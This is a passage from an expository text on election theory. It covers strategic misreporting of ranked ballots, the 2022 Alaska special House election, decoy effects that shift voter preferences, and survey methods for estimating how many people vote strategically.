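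The manoeuvre can succeed when B and C are closer in first-choice votes. Suppose two of the BCA voters had ranked C first instead, so that B started with 28 votes and C with 27. Two A supporters could then put C into the last round by ranking C first, and A would win by 53 to 47. Three or four could do the same, but five would produce a tie in the last round and six would elect C.

An A supporter would need to know the totals to within a few votes to attempt this safely. A push-over voter in a two-round election also needs good information, but can vote for A in the final, and that second vote helps show whether the first was strategic. The instant-runoff voter never votes for A in the final, so a CAB ballot cast as a push-over looks the same as one cast out of real support for C. Without evidence that the voter had very precise expectations, real support is the more likely explanation.

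### Rankings that strategy cannot explain

A lower rank can affect the result only after every candidate above it has dropped out. Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, builds this restriction into a general formula for the chance that one instant-runoff ballot changes the winner. Because of the restriction, the ballots ABC and ACB have the same effect while A is in the race. If A drops out, ACB helps C against B. An ABC voter who switches to ACB therefore can't help A and may help elect C.

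Moving a rival down to help one's favourite is called burying. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, note that plurality, two-round runoff and instant runoff create no incentive for it, while the Borda count does. In Maskin's Borda example, 55 percent of voters rank the candidates yxz and 45 percent rank them xyz, so y wins narrowly. If the 45 percent bury y by writing xzy, x wins instead. Under instant runoff, y wins either way because it has a majority of first choices.

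The same reasoning sorts all six rankings that an ABC voter could submit in a three-candidate race.

| Ballot | What an ABC voter could gain from it |
|---|---|
| ABC | This is the sincere ballot |
| BAC | It may keep B in the race instead of A (compromise) |
| CAB | It may keep C in the race instead of B (push-over) |
| ACB | Nothing that ABC would not achieve |
| BCA | Nothing that BAC would not achieve |
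| CBA | Nothing that CAB would not achieve |

The last three ballots list the two lower candidates in the order opposite to this voter's preference. Their order on the ballot matters only if the top-ranked candidate is eliminated and those two remain, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less.

Suppose a voter told a pollster ABC and then wrote BCA on the ballot. Compromising on B would explain why B moved to the top, but not why C moved above A. The voter may have come to prefer C to A, or may have filled in the lower ranks carelessly. Those ranks matter only if B is eliminated, so a voter who was certain that B would survive had little reason to order them carefully. The ballot is therefore stronger evidence of a changed preference when B was in danger of elimination.

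This inference also weakens when there are more candidates. If A is eliminated from a four-way race, three candidates remain, and the voter may again have reason to compromise. A voter who prefers ABCD might write ACBD to keep C in the race as the best hope against D. That can't help A, but it might stop D from winning. A reversal in the middle of a long ranking can therefore be strategic.

### What does a blank rank mean?

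Many instant-runoff elections let voters leave ranks blank. If an ABC voter ranks only A, the ballot counts for A until A is eliminated. The ballot then leaves the count, and officials call it exhausted.

Ranking other candidates below A can't hurt A, so leaving them unranked can't help A. A voter might still leave them unranked, mistakenly fearing that ranking them would help a rival beat A. Under some other rules, that fear would be justified. In *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, Lieberman and Jones (2026) compared two ways of scoring incomplete ballots under rules that elect several winners. Under two of them, k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, the scoring method they call optimistic encouraged voters to bury rivals, while the pessimistic one encouraged voters to leave rivals unranked.

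Voting theorists often treat unranked candidates as tied for last place. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) describes the alternative of treating an unranked candidate as not comparable with any other. Even the tied-for-last reading assumes too much about what a voter wants, because someone who writes only A may be indifferent between B and C, may know nothing about them, or may have a firm preference and not bother to record it. According to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), there is no known study that thoroughly examines why people cast short ballots.

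Short ballots are common. According to the same paper, the median share of ballots with only one name is 35 percent in American three-candidate races without a strong majority candidate. If someone writes ABC in one election and only A in the next, we can't tell from the second ballot whether the voter still prefers B to C.

A voter may have marked a rank that appears blank in the data. *Counting by the Book* (2026) compares ways of handling defective ballots in Alaska. In one example, a voter ranks one candidate first, marks two names at the next rank and ranks others below them. One treatment ignores the double mark and everything after it, although the lower marks clearly show whom the voter preferred among the rest.

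Missing ranks seldom decide who wins. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) uses several models of voters' preferences to fill in the exhausted ballots from 110 contests in New York City, Alaska and Portland. In 107 of the contests, completing the ballots was very unlikely to change the outcome. The models predict how thousands of short ballots would divide, but they don't show which preferences any one voter left out.

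### How much do voters stand to gain?

How likely a ballot is to be a misreport depends partly on how often misreporting would have helped the voter. Eggers and Nowacki took voters' preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. For each respondent, they compared the sincere ballot with the ballot that had the highest expected utility, under both plurality and instant runoff. They defined a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting as the expected benefit of casting the best ballot instead of always the sincere one, and averaged this benefit across the surveys.

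They repeated the calculation with different assumptions about how well voters can predict the result and how many of the other voters are strategic. They say earlier work left out the uncertainty voters face when they decide, and they also wanted to relax the usual assumption that everyone else votes sincerely.

When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically, the average gain was about five times higher under plurality. The gap widened when predictions were less precise and strategic voting was more widespread. The main calculation keeps preferences the same under both rules, but the conclusions also held when Eggers and Nowacki let the rule affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

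When voters had precise beliefs and everyone else voted sincerely, a larger proportion of voters benefited from strategy under instant runoff than under plurality, and in some electorates the proportion was much larger. The average gain was still far smaller under instant runoff, so each of these voters must typically have had little to gain. Their opportunities tended to disappear when beliefs became less precise or other voters became strategic.

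Electorate 1 suggests why other people's strategy matters so much. Under plurality, every voter who leaves A weakens A and gives the remaining supporters more reason to follow. Under instant runoff, B needs only two of A's voters to survive, so once two have moved, the other 29 gain nothing by following.

Baltz offers possible counterevidence. In simulations that gave electorates the same preferences under instant runoff and plurality, a single ballot had a similar chance of changing the winner under either rule. Baltz takes this as a sign that the two rules may offer similar strategic opportunities, but stresses that the simulations are highly stylised. The simulations also compare casting a ballot with not voting, and a sincere ballot can change the winner too. Two rules could therefore give voters equal influence but differ in how often a voter would do better by misreporting their preferences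 than by voting sincerely, which Eggers and Nowacki measured.

Green-Armytage and colleagues also found instant runoff hard to exploit. They simulated three-candidate elections under 54 voting rules, drawing voters' preferences from six sources, and counted how often no group of voters could get a winner they all preferred by changing their ballots. Leaving aside dictatorial rules, the two most resistant were instant runoff and a variant that first checks whether some candidate beats every rival head to head.

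On this evidence, an observer who knows only that an instant-runoff voter moved B above A should give strategy less weight as an explanation than under plurality. The observer would have a reason to give strategy more weight if A had seemed likely to eliminate B and then lose to C.

### The most that one misreport can be worth

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* is less reassuring about both runoff rules. It measures how many extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot would be needed, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good as the voter's best misreport. The measure needs no utilities or probabilities. For n voters, the number is n − 1 under both two-round and instant runoff, but only about half that under plurality.

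The proof constructs an election with 101 voters and four candidates in which one misreport has this much power. One voter ranks the candidates ABCD, 25 rank them BCDA, 25 rank them CDBA and 50 put D first.

- If everyone is sincere, A drops out of the instant runoff and that one ballot passes to B. B then has 26 votes to C's 25, so C drops out and D wins.
- If the first voter ranks C on top, C has 26 votes and B has 25. B drops out instead, and C beats D by 51 to 50.

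The voter gets their third choice instead of their last. If ties go against them, D would still win with 99 extra ABCD ballots, and A would need 100 for a majority.

The same comparison is less extreme in Electorate 1, though still lopsided. Under either runoff rule, two misreports elect B, while A's supporters would need 15 more sincere ABC ballots to keep C from winning. Under plurality, it takes 12 misreports to elect B or 10 more sincere ballots to elect A.

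The theorem is consistent with the average gains in the surveys. It gives the largest advantage that any set of ballots could produce, however improbable, while Eggers and Nowacki averaged over electorates resembling real ones. Its n − 1 result assumes at least four candidates, certain electorate sizes and unfavourable tie-breaking, so it does not establish the same figure for three-candidate races. The theorem does not show how often an opportunity to gain such an advantage occurs or whether a voter would notice it.

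### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held a special election on 16 August 2022 for a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. The state later released the cast vote record, an anonymous file of individual rankings. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) used this file to reconstruct the ballots.

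| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Peltola, Palin and Begich received 40, 31 and 29 percent of first choices, the same shares as C, A and B in Electorate 1. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

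Without Palin, the same ballots would have elected Begich over Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. Graham-Squire and McCune tell this as a story about an electorate that picks Begich over Peltola, then switches to Peltola on hearing that Palin is also available. They ask how a candidate the voters like even less could "cause them to change their minds". As in Electorate 1, one fixed set of rankings produces both results.

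Clelland (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* that the official round totals could not show that Begich would have beaten each rival head to head, because the count never reached the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's voters. Only the full record showed this. In *When Things Get Worse*, litarvan reached the same conclusion with Warren D. Smith from a separate analysis of the released files. Both sources favour a different voting rule, but their totals differ only slightly from those in other analyses.

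The 21,272 ballots that name only Palin leave some doubt, because they show no preference between Begich and Peltola and outnumber Begich's lead of 8,408. If all those voters had turned out for a two-way race, Peltola would have needed 14,841 of them, or about 70 percent, to overtake him. Only about 10 percent of the Palin voters who marked a second choice chose Peltola. Those who left it blank may have had different preferences, but the difference would have had to be very large to erase Begich's lead.

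### Which Alaskans could have gained?

The 34,049 voters who ranked Palin, then Begich, then Peltola got their last choice. Palin led Begich by 5,163 first-choice votes, and each of these voters who moved Begich to the top would have closed the gap by two. If 2,582 of them (about one in thirteen) had done so, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won. Some of the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin may have had the same opportunity, but their ballots do not show whether they preferred Begich to Peltola.

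Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 6,000 of these 34,049 voters had stayed at home, Palin would have dropped out first and Begich would have beaten Peltola, a result the voters preferred to the one they got by voting sincerely. This is a no-show paradox, in which a group gets a better result by not voting. A voter might therefore stay at home to affect the result, without any change in preferences, though probably few people did so for that reason.

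The right choice was less obvious before the count. Palin came within 5,240 votes of Peltola in the last round, so her supporters could reasonably have thought she might win. Suppose one of them had utilities of 10 for Palin, 6 for Begich and 0 for Peltola, and thought Palin had a 50 percent chance of beating Peltola in the final round and Begich a 90 percent chance. This voter's expected utility was 5.4 if Begich reached the final round and 5 if Palin did, so compromising by ranking Begich first was slightly better. If the voter put Begich's chance at 80 percent instead, the expected utility with him in the final round fell to 4.8, and the sincere ballot was best.

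Some Palin supporters may have compromised anyway by ranking Begich first. Their ballots would be among the 27,053 that rank Begich, Palin, Peltola, and would look the same as those of sincere Begich supporters. Such compromising hardly affects the finding that Begich would have won without Palin, because these voters still truthfully rank Begich above Peltola. It would only exaggerate Begich's lead over Palin, which was 101,217 to 63,618 on the recorded ballots.

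The ballot record could also contain an undetected push-over. Graham-Squire and McCune show that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have lost. Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would still have beaten Peltola in the final round. If those 6,000 had actually wanted Peltola to win and had voted for Palin to keep Begich out of the final round, they would have cast the same ballots, and the plan would have worked. There is no evidence that anybody did this, and it would have required remarkable foresight, but the ballots alone cannot rule it out.

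Such elections seem to be rare. When Graham-Squire and McCune wrote, they knew of only one other American ranked-choice election that had failed to elect a candidate who would have beaten every rival one-on-one, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods*, which covers about 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland, finds instant runoff among the rules least prone to spoilers. Alaska still uses instant runoff, after voters rejected a repeal in November 2026 by 53.52 to 46.48 percent in the unofficial count (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

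### One voter under three rules

The table shows a voter who prefers A throughout, with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. As before, s is B's chance of beating C in a final, and q is A's chance of doing so.

| Rule | Tempting misreport | When it pays | What the ballot seems to say | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | B is much likelier than A to be in a close contest with C: 6·p(BC) > 8·p(AB) + 10·p(AC) | B is the favourite | The voter returns to A when C withdraws or when A overtakes B in the polls |
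| Two-round runoff | B in the first round | C is sure of a place in the final, A and B are competing for the other, and 6s > 10q | B is the favourite, and a second vote for B against C seems to confirm it | A vote for A in a final against B, which rarely takes place if the misreport succeeds |
| Two-round runoff | C in the first round | B would beat A in a final, C can overtake B, and q is above 60 percent | C is the favourite | A vote for A in the final against C, although a change of mind between rounds would look the same |
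| Instant runoff | BAC | C is sure to survive the first elimination, A and B are competing to join C, and 6s > 10q | The voter prefers B to A | Nothing on the ballot; a separate choice between A and B would |
| Instant runoff | CAB | B would beat A, C can overtake B, and q is above 60 percent even with this ballot counting for C | The voter prefers C to both A and B | Nothing on the ballot; a separate choice between A and C would |

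## When a third candidate changes the preference itself

The strategic voter in the previous sections wants A to win both before and after C enters. But C's entry could also lead a voter to prefer B to A. A vote for B is then sincere, and an observer would be right to conclude that the voter's preferences changed. Experiments suggest that this can happen even when hardly anyone wants C.

### A decoy on two issues

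Suppose a voter scores each candidate out of 10 on economic policy and foreign policy, then takes a weighted average.

| Candidate | Economic policy | Foreign policy | Average with 55% of the weight on the economy | Average with 45% on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6.65 | 6.35 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.35 | 5.65 |

With 55 percent of the weight on the economy, the voter ranks the candidates ABC. B beats C on both issues, so B "dominates" C. A does not dominate C, because C has the better foreign policy. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* restates the original definition, under which an option is "asymmetrically dominated" if one alternative dominates it and another does not. Nobody who goes by these scores has a reason to choose C over B, but C's presence can still make people more likely to choose B over A. Psychologists call this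 the attraction effect. It is the best known of the decoy effects, in which a third option shifts people's preference between two others.

The attraction effect violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Regularity, as the psychologist R. Duncan Luce called it, is a relative of contraction consistency that applies to probabilities. Sincere voters with fixed orderings satisfy it, because C can only take votes from A and B. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009) recount in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore* that Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that people's choices sometimes violate regularity.

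In an election, C's arrival could also lead some people to vote for B as a compromise. But someone choosing a product for themselves gets whatever they pick, so they have no strategic reason to pick anything but their favourite. If a new product raises the share of an old one, strategy is not the explanation.

### Why would a decoy work?

One explanation is that C changes how much weight the voter gives each issue. Two of the three candidates are now strong on foreign policy, which may draw the voter's attention to it. If the economy's weight falls from 55 to 45 percent, B overtakes A, as in the last column of the table.

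Another explanation is that C changes how good the other candidates seem. B has the worst economic policy when only A and B are running, but C's is even worse. A simple model rescales each issue so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. With 55 percent of the weight on the economy, A scores 0.55 and B 0.45 before C enters. When C enters, B's economic score rises from 0 to 0.25, which lifts B's total to 0.59. A still has 0.55, so the voter now prefers B, although the weights are the same.

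A voter who finds it hard to compare A with B may also use a rule of thumb, choosing B because B is clearly better than C, while A is not clearly better than B or C. This voter may never have had a firm preference between A and B, so calling the choice a "preference change" would be misleading.

Whichever explanation is right, a decoy should mostly affect voters who are nearly indifferent. In the example, A leads B by only 0.3 points. A voter who put 80 percent of the weight on the economy would rate A 1.8 points above B, and that weight would have to fall below 50 percent before the voter preferred B.

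### A decoy that appears and then vanishes

Hedgcock and colleagues asked what happens when the third option drops out. In their pilot study, 113 students read about three unnamed presidential candidates rated on economic and international policy. One candidate, the decoy, resembled one of the others but was better on at least one of the two issues.

Some of the students learned at the start that the decoy was unavailable, and chose between the other two candidates. The rest chose from all three, then had to imagine that a week had passed and the decoy had become unavailable, and chose again. The similar candidate got 19 percent of the choices when the decoy was unavailable from the start, but 39 percent when the decoy became unavailable later.

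Of the students who could choose the decoy at first, 72 percent did so and 28 percent chose the dissimilar candidate. When the decoy was no longer available, 54 percent of its supporters moved to the similar candidate and the rest to the dissimilar one. Fixed preferences would not produce the difference between the two groups, even though these moves look like vote transfers in a runoff. Both groups ended with a choice between the same two candidates, so with fixed preferences they should have split in about the same way.

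Strategy can't explain the difference either. The students did not know that the decoy would disappear, so they could not have used their first choice to prepare for the second, as a push-over voter does. When they chose again, only two candidates were left, so they had no third candidate to keep out.

Further experiments gave similar results.

| Options | Participants | Share choosing the similar option: decoy unavailable from the start | Share choosing it: decoy available, then gone |
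|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates (pilot) | 113 | 19% | 39% |
| Beers, decoy worse than the similar beer | 61 | 68% | 87% |
| Beers, decoy better but dearer | 61 | 61% | 87% |
| Health plans, cruises, houses and cars | 48 | 34% | 50% |
| Presidential candidates (second study) | 118 | 39% | 58% |
| Beers, decoy cheaper than the similar beer | 109 | 45% | 64% |

In the second study of presidential candidates, some students considered the three candidates but did not choose one before the decoy became unavailable. Of these students, 54 percent later picked the candidate similar to the decoy, compared with 60 percent of those who had made a first choice. The difference was not significant, so considering the decoy seems to be enough to shift preferences.

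The last beer experiment tested possible mechanisms. The similar beer had a quality rating of 74 and cost $6.50, while its rival had a rating of 63 and cost $4.40. Students who had never been able to choose the decoy said that price and quality mattered about equally. Those who had been able to choose it said that quality, the strength it shared with the similar beer, mattered more. Their impressions of the similar beer's price and quality did not change in the way a shift in perceived value would predict. Hedgcock and colleagues therefore favour a shift in the weight given to each attribute, together with a tendency to replace a lost option with a similar one. However, the students rated importance after choosing, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. Hedgcock and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

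The control groups also read about the decoy, so most of these comparisons do not show what would have happened if it had never existed. The last experiment, however, included a pretest without any decoy, in which 42 percent chose the similar beer, close to the 45 percent in the control group. Describing an unavailable decoy apparently had little effect there.

Hedgcock and colleagues suggest that Nader could have helped Gore in 2000 by entering the race and then leaving it. This goes well beyond their evidence, because the students knew nothing about the candidates except two ratings and only imagined the week's delay. Still, the experiments show that a preference can change when a third option appears and stay changed after that option is gone, whereas a compromise voter would go back to A once C withdrew.

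### From Perot to invented candidates

Evidence from real campaigns is harder to interpret. Yigang Pan, Sue O'Curry and Robert Pitts studied the 1992 US presidential election, in which Ross Perot ran against George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. According to Hedgcock and colleagues, Pan's team found that Perot's entry helped whichever major candidate people saw as more similar to him. Vote-splitting would have hurt that candidate, because he and Perot would have competed for the same supporters. But strategic voting could have contributed to the result. A voter who feared a Perot victory might have switched to the major candidate who resembled Perot, if that candidate seemed more likely to beat him.

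In *The Illusion of Political Independence*, Knafo and Weinberger (2025) studied how third-party candidates affect moderate voters in US presidential elections. They found that a third candidate's timing and perceived viability influenced voters' preferences, and that the effects were strongest when the candidate stayed in the race until election day. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, since an effect can persist after the decoy leaves but be weaker.

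Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether voters move toward or away from the major candidate who resembles the newcomer. Knafo and Weinberger's results suggest that the direction depends on the newcomer's credibility. According to Adelphi University, where both researchers work, participants who saw the third candidate as a serious contender tended to prefer the similar major candidate, while those who saw the third candidate as unserious moved toward the dissimilar one.

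Strategic voters also consider a candidate's credibility, so a serious contender could shift votes in the same way without changing anyone's preferences. But a strategic voter who cares only about the result can ignore a C who has no chance. Strategic voting therefore does not easily explain why an unserious C would drive voters away from B, the major candidate C resembles. Those voters may have thought less of B after hearing similar views from someone they did not take seriously.

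Knafo attributes the effect to a change in how voters weigh issues. He told the university that voters who are torn between candidates are often considering several issues without knowing how they prioritise them, and that a third candidate can suddenly make one issue count for much more. Knafo and Weinberger regard the effect as partly unconscious, although they did not measure unconscious attitudes directly.

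Other political experiments suggest that a new candidate can change how voters perceive the existing ones. Wang and Chen, in *Extreme Candidates as the Beneficent Spoiler*, argue that an extreme candidate widens the range of positions, which makes the moderate on the same side look more moderate. Their survey experiments in the United States and Taiwan support this. A voter who wants a moderate could therefore switch to B after a more extreme C enters, even if neither B's policies nor the voter's own views have changed.

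In *Who Else Is Running*, Loepp (2020) asked American voters to evaluate candidates alone or alongside a challenger. Under some conditions, both Republicans and Democrats rated their party's candidates differently when a challenger was present, though the effect differed between the parties. Rating a candidate does not help elect anyone, so these voters had no obvious strategic reason to change their answers.

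### How reliable are decoy effects?

Decoy effects have a reputation for being fragile. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, review experiments in which the effect vanished or reversed. In one, people chose between pictures of apples and oranges, and a mouldy apple or bruised orange used as a decoy did not have the expected effect. Other experiments suggested that the layout of the information or the order of the options could remove or reverse the effect.

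Hasan and colleagues then tested these possibilities in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before data collection. Their 2,293 participants chose between consumer goods such as apartments, laptops and paper towels, each described by two attributes. Most of them also saw a decoy. The descriptions used either numbers or bar graphs, in two layouts and six orders, for 24 combinations.

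The attraction effect appeared in 23 of the 24 combinations. In the other, the result was in the same direction but was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Overall, people picked the option the decoy favoured about 60 percent of the time, excluding the few choices of the decoy itself. Since the decoy was equally likely to favour either option, this means swapping one decoy for the other changed an option's share by about 20 percentage points on average.

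Presentation still affected the size of the effect. The favoured option's share was 62 percent with numbers and 58 percent with graphs. It was 66 percent when the options appeared in the order decoy, favoured option, competitor, but about 57 percent when the competitor was between the other two. The layout made no difference on average, contrary to an earlier finding.

The effect was smaller in an experiment with real money. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2019) had 207 people choose between gambles and paid each of them according to one of their choices. Swapping the decoys changed a gamble's share by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 24 in an earlier experiment by Kaisa Herne. Castillo also measured the effect of adding a decoy to a pair, which is closer to what happens when C enters a race. The safer gamble gained about 5 points from its decoy, and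 the riskier one gained 1, which was not significant. Almost half of the participants chose the same way nearly every time, with or without decoys.

Castillo's results also cast doubt on one version of the weight explanation, in which people care less about differences on an attribute when the decoy stretches its range. Decoys that stretched the range further did not produce a clearly stronger effect. When decoys stretched the range just as far but were inferior to both gambles, the attraction effect disappeared or reversed. Only 3 of the 207 participants chose as this explanation predicts, while the choices of 68 fitted a change in the method of choosing, such as the rule of thumb. These results conflict with the conclusion Hedgcock and colleagues drew from their students' ratings, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

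Even the direction of a decoy effect can be hard to predict. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood offered online workers a choice of counting jobs that differed in difficulty and length. A decoy made workers less likely to choose the job it resembled. Context effects persisted after workers had done the jobs they chose and had a chance to learn what they liked, so familiarity with the candidates may not protect voters from such effects.

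Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, note that the attraction effect is robust when options are numeric but rare in humans when options are visual. The experiments with presidential candidates rated on two issues therefore used a format that favours the effect. Voters rarely see candidates as rows of scores, so a campaign of speeches and advertisements may not produce an effect of the same size. A decoy effect could explain why a particular voter moved from A to B, but the observer would need evidence that the voter was nearly indifferent between the two and that C resembled B.

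### Does the voter want something different?

People use "preference change" for several effects that C's arrival can have on a voter. These effects differ in whether the voter's priorities change and whether the voter now wants a different candidate to win.

| What changes | Different priorities? | Could the voter now want B to win? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight the voter gives an issue | Yes | Yes |
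| What the voter believes about A or B | No | Yes |
| Which candidate looks like the winner, for a voter who likes to back winners | No | No |
| Which candidates look viable, for a strategic voter | No | No |

A new weighting is the most fundamental of these changes, because the voter now cares more about foreign policy relative to the economy. But weights can also depend on beliefs. If C's campaign convinces a voter that war is likely, the voter may give foreign policy more weight only because they have always wanted to be safe. They would have given it the same weight earlier if they had had the same information.

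Information about the candidates can reverse a voter's ranking without changing the voter's priorities. Suppose a voter preferred A to B until C revealed in a debate that A had voted for a tax the voter opposes. The voter would then want B to win. This is a preference change in the sense used here, even though the voter still wants the same tax policy as before.

### What the list of candidates reveals

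C's presence on the ballot can also give voters information, even if C says nothing. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant where the waiter offers salmon or steak. The diner would order steak in a good restaurant but doubts that this is one, so he asks for salmon. The waiter then says that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The diner detests both but changes his order to steak, because a restaurant that serves such dishes probably has a good cook.

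The diner chose salmon from the shorter menu and steak from the longer one, which violates contraction consistency even though nothing is wrong with the diner's preferences. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the diner, a bad steak 2 and the salmon 6. If the diner thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the cook is good, steak has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so salmon is better. If the longer menu raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected utility of steak rises to 8.4, so steak is better. The diner's belief about the cook has changed, but the diner likes each dish as much as before.

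The list of candidates can be informative in the same way. Suppose C, a senior colleague of A, decides to run against A. A voter might infer that people who know A well have serious doubts about A, and switch from A to B, even if the voter likes C least. Sen's tea guest, who stayed away after the host also offered cocaine, may have come to doubt the host in a similar way.

This voter chooses B because C's decision to run is a bad sign about A, not to keep C from winning. That sign would remain if C withdrew, so the voter would still vote for B. A vote for B after C withdraws is therefore evidence that the voter now wants B to win, but it doesn't show whether a new priority or a new belief caused the change.

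### Backing the winner

A bandwagon voter wants to have voted for the winning side, so C's entry can change their vote by changing who is ahead. Suppose A leads B by 52 to 48 in a two-way poll, and C then enters and takes 10 points from A. B now leads with 48 to A's 42 and C's 10, so the bandwagon voter switches from A to B. The voter may still think A would be the better winner, and the switch isn't a compromise to stop C, because C is too far behind to win.

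Even a very weak wish to back the winner can decide a vote. Suppose B has a 70 percent chance of winning and A has a 25 percent chance, and the voter who values a win for A at 10 and a win for B at 6 also gains g from having voted for the winner. On average, voting for B brings this voter 0.45g more of that gain than voting for A, but it makes A slightly less likely to win. Even if the chance of a tie between A and B were 8 in 100,000, as in the very close British contest described earlier, A's smaller chance would lower the expected value of the result by only 2 × 0.00008 × 4 = 0.00064. The voter therefore chooses B if g is above about 0.0014.

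Some people who follow the polls may think that the majority is usually right and treat B's lead as a sign that B is the better candidate. They come to want B to win because of new information, however poor. Voters may also read more about candidates who seem likely to win, and come to like them for what they find. In both cases the poll changes voters' beliefs about the candidates as well as about the result.

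Compromise voters and bandwagon voters respond differently to polls. When B is far ahead of C, a compromise voter has little reason to desert A, while a bandwagon voter is most strongly drawn to B. A bandwagon voter may also choose B over A when no third candidate is running, which a voter who prefers A and cares only about the result would never do.

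## Measuring preferences apart from the vote

A compromise voter, a bandwagon voter and a voter who has come to prefer B can all cast the same ballot. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence of each voter's preferences beyond the ballot. Political scientists usually survey voters. Economists tend to distrust stated preferences, and some have inferred preferences from election results instead. Experimenters pay participants according to who wins, so they know each participant's preferences in advance.

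### Asking voters for their reasons

The British Election Study has shown respondents a card with four possible reasons for their vote. One was that they really preferred another party, but it had no chance of winning in their constituency. Some researchers counted everyone who picked this reason as a strategic voter, according to Blais and Degan's 2017 review of the field, *L’étude empirique du vote stratégique*.

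That reason covers both parts of a compromise vote, a preference for another party and a belief that it could not win. But a respondent who agrees with only one part has no good way to answer. The answers also depend on which other reasons are on the card. Blais and Degan note that this method gives higher estimates than others do.

Asking people to explain their vote in their own words causes different problems. In the British surveys that Eggers and Vivyan used, between 5 and 12 percent of voters, depending on the year, gave no explanation. Others gave ambiguous ones. "I dread a Tory government", for example, could come from a compromise voter or from someone whose favorite party was the Conservatives' main rival. Some said they had voted for the best party, although they had rated another party higher.

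Researchers can rely less on such explanations by asking about preferences, expectations and the vote separately. For one British and four Canadian elections, André Blais and his co-authors counted voters as strategic if they met two conditions: their top-rated party was not among the two they thought had the best chance locally, and they voted for whichever of those two they liked better. Between 10 and 15 percent of voters met the first condition, and between 3 and 5 percent met both.

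In a survey of the 2002 French presidential election, Blais found that only 1 percent of respondents preferred an outsider, thought the outsider had little chance, and voted instead for one of the favourites, Jacques Chirac or Lionel Jospin. Another 8.5 percent preferred Chirac or Jospin, thought he had a good chance and planned to vote for him in the second round, but voted in the first for a weaker candidate whom they considered best on an issue they cared about. Blais interpreted these votes as warnings to the front-runners and concluded that they kept Jospin out of the second round, which Jean-Marie Le Pen reached instead.

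Some of these voters may not have been sending a message. A voter who thinks a candidate is best on an important issue may have liked that candidate best when they voted. Blais and Degan advise caution in classifying such votes as strategic or sincere.

### Inferring strategy from a statistical model

Researchers can estimate strategic voting indirectly, without using voters' reasons for their choices. They fit a statistical model that predicts each person's vote from measures of preference and of each party's viability. They then recalculate the votes as though viability had no effect and count how many change. Using this method, Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler estimated that about 7 percent of British voters in 1987 would have voted differently without strategic considerations.

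Blais, Young and Turcotte applied both approaches to the same survey, from the 1999 Ontario provincial election. Blais and Degan report that the direct approach classed 5.5 percent of votes as strategic and the indirect approach 3.6 percent. The two figures are close, but the direct approach identifies particular respondents, while the indirect approach estimates how much viability mattered across the sample.

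*A Possible Case of Strategically Targeted Strategic Voting?* describes the three researchers as sceptical of the indirect approach. That paper looked at a campaign that tried to steer strategic voters towards a particular party in selected districts. It began with a direct question, whether respondents had voted for the party they "liked the most", but the answers were inconclusive. Even a "no" would not show why the voter had deserted their favourite party.

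The indirect approach typically errs by counting unmeasured preferences as strategic voting. Suppose voters dislike a small party's leader and the survey does not ask about leaders. The party will get fewer votes than the model predicts from voters' views on the issues, and the model will attribute the shortfall to the party's poor chances. Alvarez and Nagler measured preferences only through voters' social characteristics and issue positions. Later studies added party identification and ratings of parties and leaders, and usually estimated strategic voting at below 5 percent.

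Viability is also hard to measure. Alvarez and Nagler used the previous election's results, which may be out of date or unknown to some voters. Asking voters about each party's chances gets closer to what they believed, but supporters tend to overestimate their own party. A voter who wrongly thinks their favourite can win will then seem to have had no reason to compromise, which is true given what the voter believed but not given the party's actual chances.

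### Who had a reason to desert?

Most voters have no reason to desert their favourite, so the percentage of the whole electorate that does so is a poor guide to how people behave when they have a reason. In 1996, Blais and Richard Nadeau proposed a two-step procedure that first identifies the voters who might gain from deserting, for example because their favourite is in third place or lower, and then counts how many of them did.

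Alvarez and his co-authors later used a similar procedure for two elections. About 20 percent of voters had a favourite who had finished third locally at the previous election, and about half of these would have voted differently without strategic considerations. The same behaviour can therefore be described as strategic voting by a tenth of all voters or by half of those with a strategic reason to abandon their favourite.

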